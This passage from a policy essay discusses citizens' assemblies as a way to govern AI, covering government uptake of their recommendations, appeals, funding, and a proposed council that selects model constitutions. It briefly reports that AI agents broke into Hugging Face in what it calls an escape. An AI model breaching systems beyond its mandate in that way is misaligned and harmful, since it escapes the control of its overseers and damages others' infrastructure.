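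Critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that make a decision look democratic without sharing any power. Maas and Moreno Inglés trace the concern to Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 described a ladder of participation that rises from manipulation, through token consultation, to citizen control. Delgado and colleagues add that weak participation can be worse than none if it displaces something stronger. These risks are a good reason to state the level of participation in advance, because a company that announces a level 1 forum will find it harder to claim afterwards that the public approved its product.

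### What governments do with the results

Governments mostly treat the recommendations of citizens' assemblies as advice, and their record of following it is mixed. According to LSE research on France's climate convention, the government implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form, favouring incentives over regulation. Some modified recommendations may have lost their purpose, but the combined 71% is still more than many of the government's critics assumed.

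The German evidence comes mainly from interested parties. Climate.Table's *Climate Citizens' Councils* (2025) reports a study that found 57 citizens' councils had only a marginal direct effect. The climate movement that commissioned the study had started a rival council. A site that promotes citizens' assemblies gives more positive examples in its *2025 review*, including a Bavarian municipality that planned to implement almost all of 73 recommendations. Local governments may find it easier than national ones to carry out recommendations because their decisions are smaller and have fewer powerful opponents.

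The share of an assembly's recommendations that a government adopts is only a rough measure of the assembly's influence. Some of the adopted recommendations may have been government policy already, and an assembly can affect public debate or the people who take part. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies*, which summarises 66 studies from 24 countries, covers effects on people and communities as well as on governments.

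Ireland gives its assemblies a modest mandate. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, a dedicated parliamentary committee considers an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, which must give reasons for rejecting any of them and set a timetable for those it accepts. This falls short of level 2 because nothing takes effect by default, but it prevents ministers from quietly forgetting the result. An AI company could already commit to answering an assembly's recommendations in the same way.

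Someone also has to act on an assembly's recommendations. Graham Smith, a politics professor who chairs a network on climate assemblies, observes that assemblies have had a meaningful effect where authorities prepared to receive their recommendations. These authorities often kept supporting the members afterwards so that the members could argue for their proposals. DemocracyNext recommends a public progress report after three months and then every six months.

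Developers may change a model several times in the six months between reports. *To be truly participative* describes how participation often ends when a system launches, leaving control with whoever built or commissioned it. Embedded evaluators could check for later changes, provided the company had to let the assembly see their findings.

### Appeals and independent money

A decision that most people support can still wrong someone. A rule against AI giving medical advice might protect most users but deny help to a patient who cannot reach a doctor. An appeal lets that patient challenge how the rule applies to them without reopening the whole decision. People should also be able to appeal against the process itself, for instance if organisers excluded a group or gave members misleading evidence.

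AI companies currently offer little of what participatory governance would require. McMullan and Frazier note in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that no independent body settles disputes about what a model's constitution means. Frazier has also pointed out that Meta's Oversight Board receives more appeals than it can handle. A body that heard complaints about a chatbot with a billion users would have the same problem. It could hear a few representative cases and have the company apply each ruling to similar cases.

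Funding can undermine a participatory process even when nobody interferes with the result. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees had to include the sponsors who helped fund the project, and another had planned several years of work in the hope of finding the money later. The research also has links to the industry, since one of Delgado's co-authors works at Google and two of Ovadya's work at Meta. These links show how few other sources of money there are, but they don't discredit the findings, which are unflattering to technology companies.

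A levy on AI companies, at a rate fixed by law for several years, would fund the public process without making it depend on the companies' approval. Government funding needs similar protection if the assembly is going to judge how the government uses AI.

### Which tasks suit an assembly

A serious objection to participatory governance is that it is slow. Landemore points out that the infrastructure already exists to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week. Such a poll could show what people think, but it would not give them time to hear evidence or consider each other's arguments. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic systems can be very slow, though they expect better methods to help.

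Dividing tasks sensibly would help more. Assemblies are well suited to questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. These questions change slowly enough for members to settle them before they become urgent.

Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators had to reconstruct what the agents had done, and a hundred randomly chosen people would only have slowed them down. But an assembly could have decided beforehand how serious an escape must be before a company has to report it. California set that threshold too high to cover this attack. After the investigation, an assembly could have used the findings to judge whether OpenAI had taken an unreasonable risk and whether officials had responded properly.

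In an emergency, officials must be able to act within hours. An assembly could recommend in advance when officials may shut down a model, for how long, and who must review the order, and a legislature could put those limits into law. Officials would then not have to wait for a vote during an attack, and the public would have some protection against an official who invented an emergency.

### A council that chooses model constitutions

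Frazier proposes a council of randomly chosen members that would concentrate on values. It would pick three model constitutions, and federal contractors would choose from them. Each constitution would last two years. If AI advanced so fast that one became inadequate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could call the council back and suggest amendments. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions they inherited.

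Frazier prefers a council to Congress because so many Americans distrust Congress that they would reject whatever it chose. He also rejects a vote of all users, citing Facebook's attempt to let users vote on some of its policies, which failed because too few people took part. A council chosen by lot avoids the turnout problem, though its 100 members would still have to earn the trust of everybody else.

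Using contracts also avoids a legal obstacle. McMullan and Frazier argue that a law dictating the values in a company's constitution would often violate the First Amendment, because the document expresses the company's views. The government has more freedom as a customer, since it can decline to buy a model that does not meet its specifications. The council's choice would therefore have a practical effect without binding everyone.

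A president could abuse the same power by using contracts to impose his own politics on models, and a federal executive order against "woke AI" already relies on that power. Frazier's plan would be safer because randomly chosen citizens would make the selection and companies would have three options. But it would need a law to stop officials from adding their own ideological conditions.

Of the nine requirements, the plan is strongest on its mandate and the time it gives members to learn. It is weaker on independent information because industry experts would help compile the training material. Members could choose only from drafts that others had submitted, so they might end up with three written by AI companies. Frazier's outline also lacks a voting method, a route of appeal and a source of funding. The voting method matters because the council could face a cycle like Ada, Ben and Chloe's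 whenever it had more than three drafts to choose from.

A company might also give up government work to keep a constitution the council had rejected, much as Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep two restrictions on Claude's use.

McMullan and Frazier discuss a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that could address dangers serious enough to need a rule no company can decline. All AI constitutions would share a "kernel" requiring AI to follow the law, be honest, accept correction and avoid causing mass destruction, but they could differ on everything else. McMullan and Frazier think a government could mandate minimal safety provisions of this kind and leave companies, and perhaps one day individuals, to write the rest. An assembly could help decide what belonged in the kernel, but users could still try to train those requirements out of an open-weight model.
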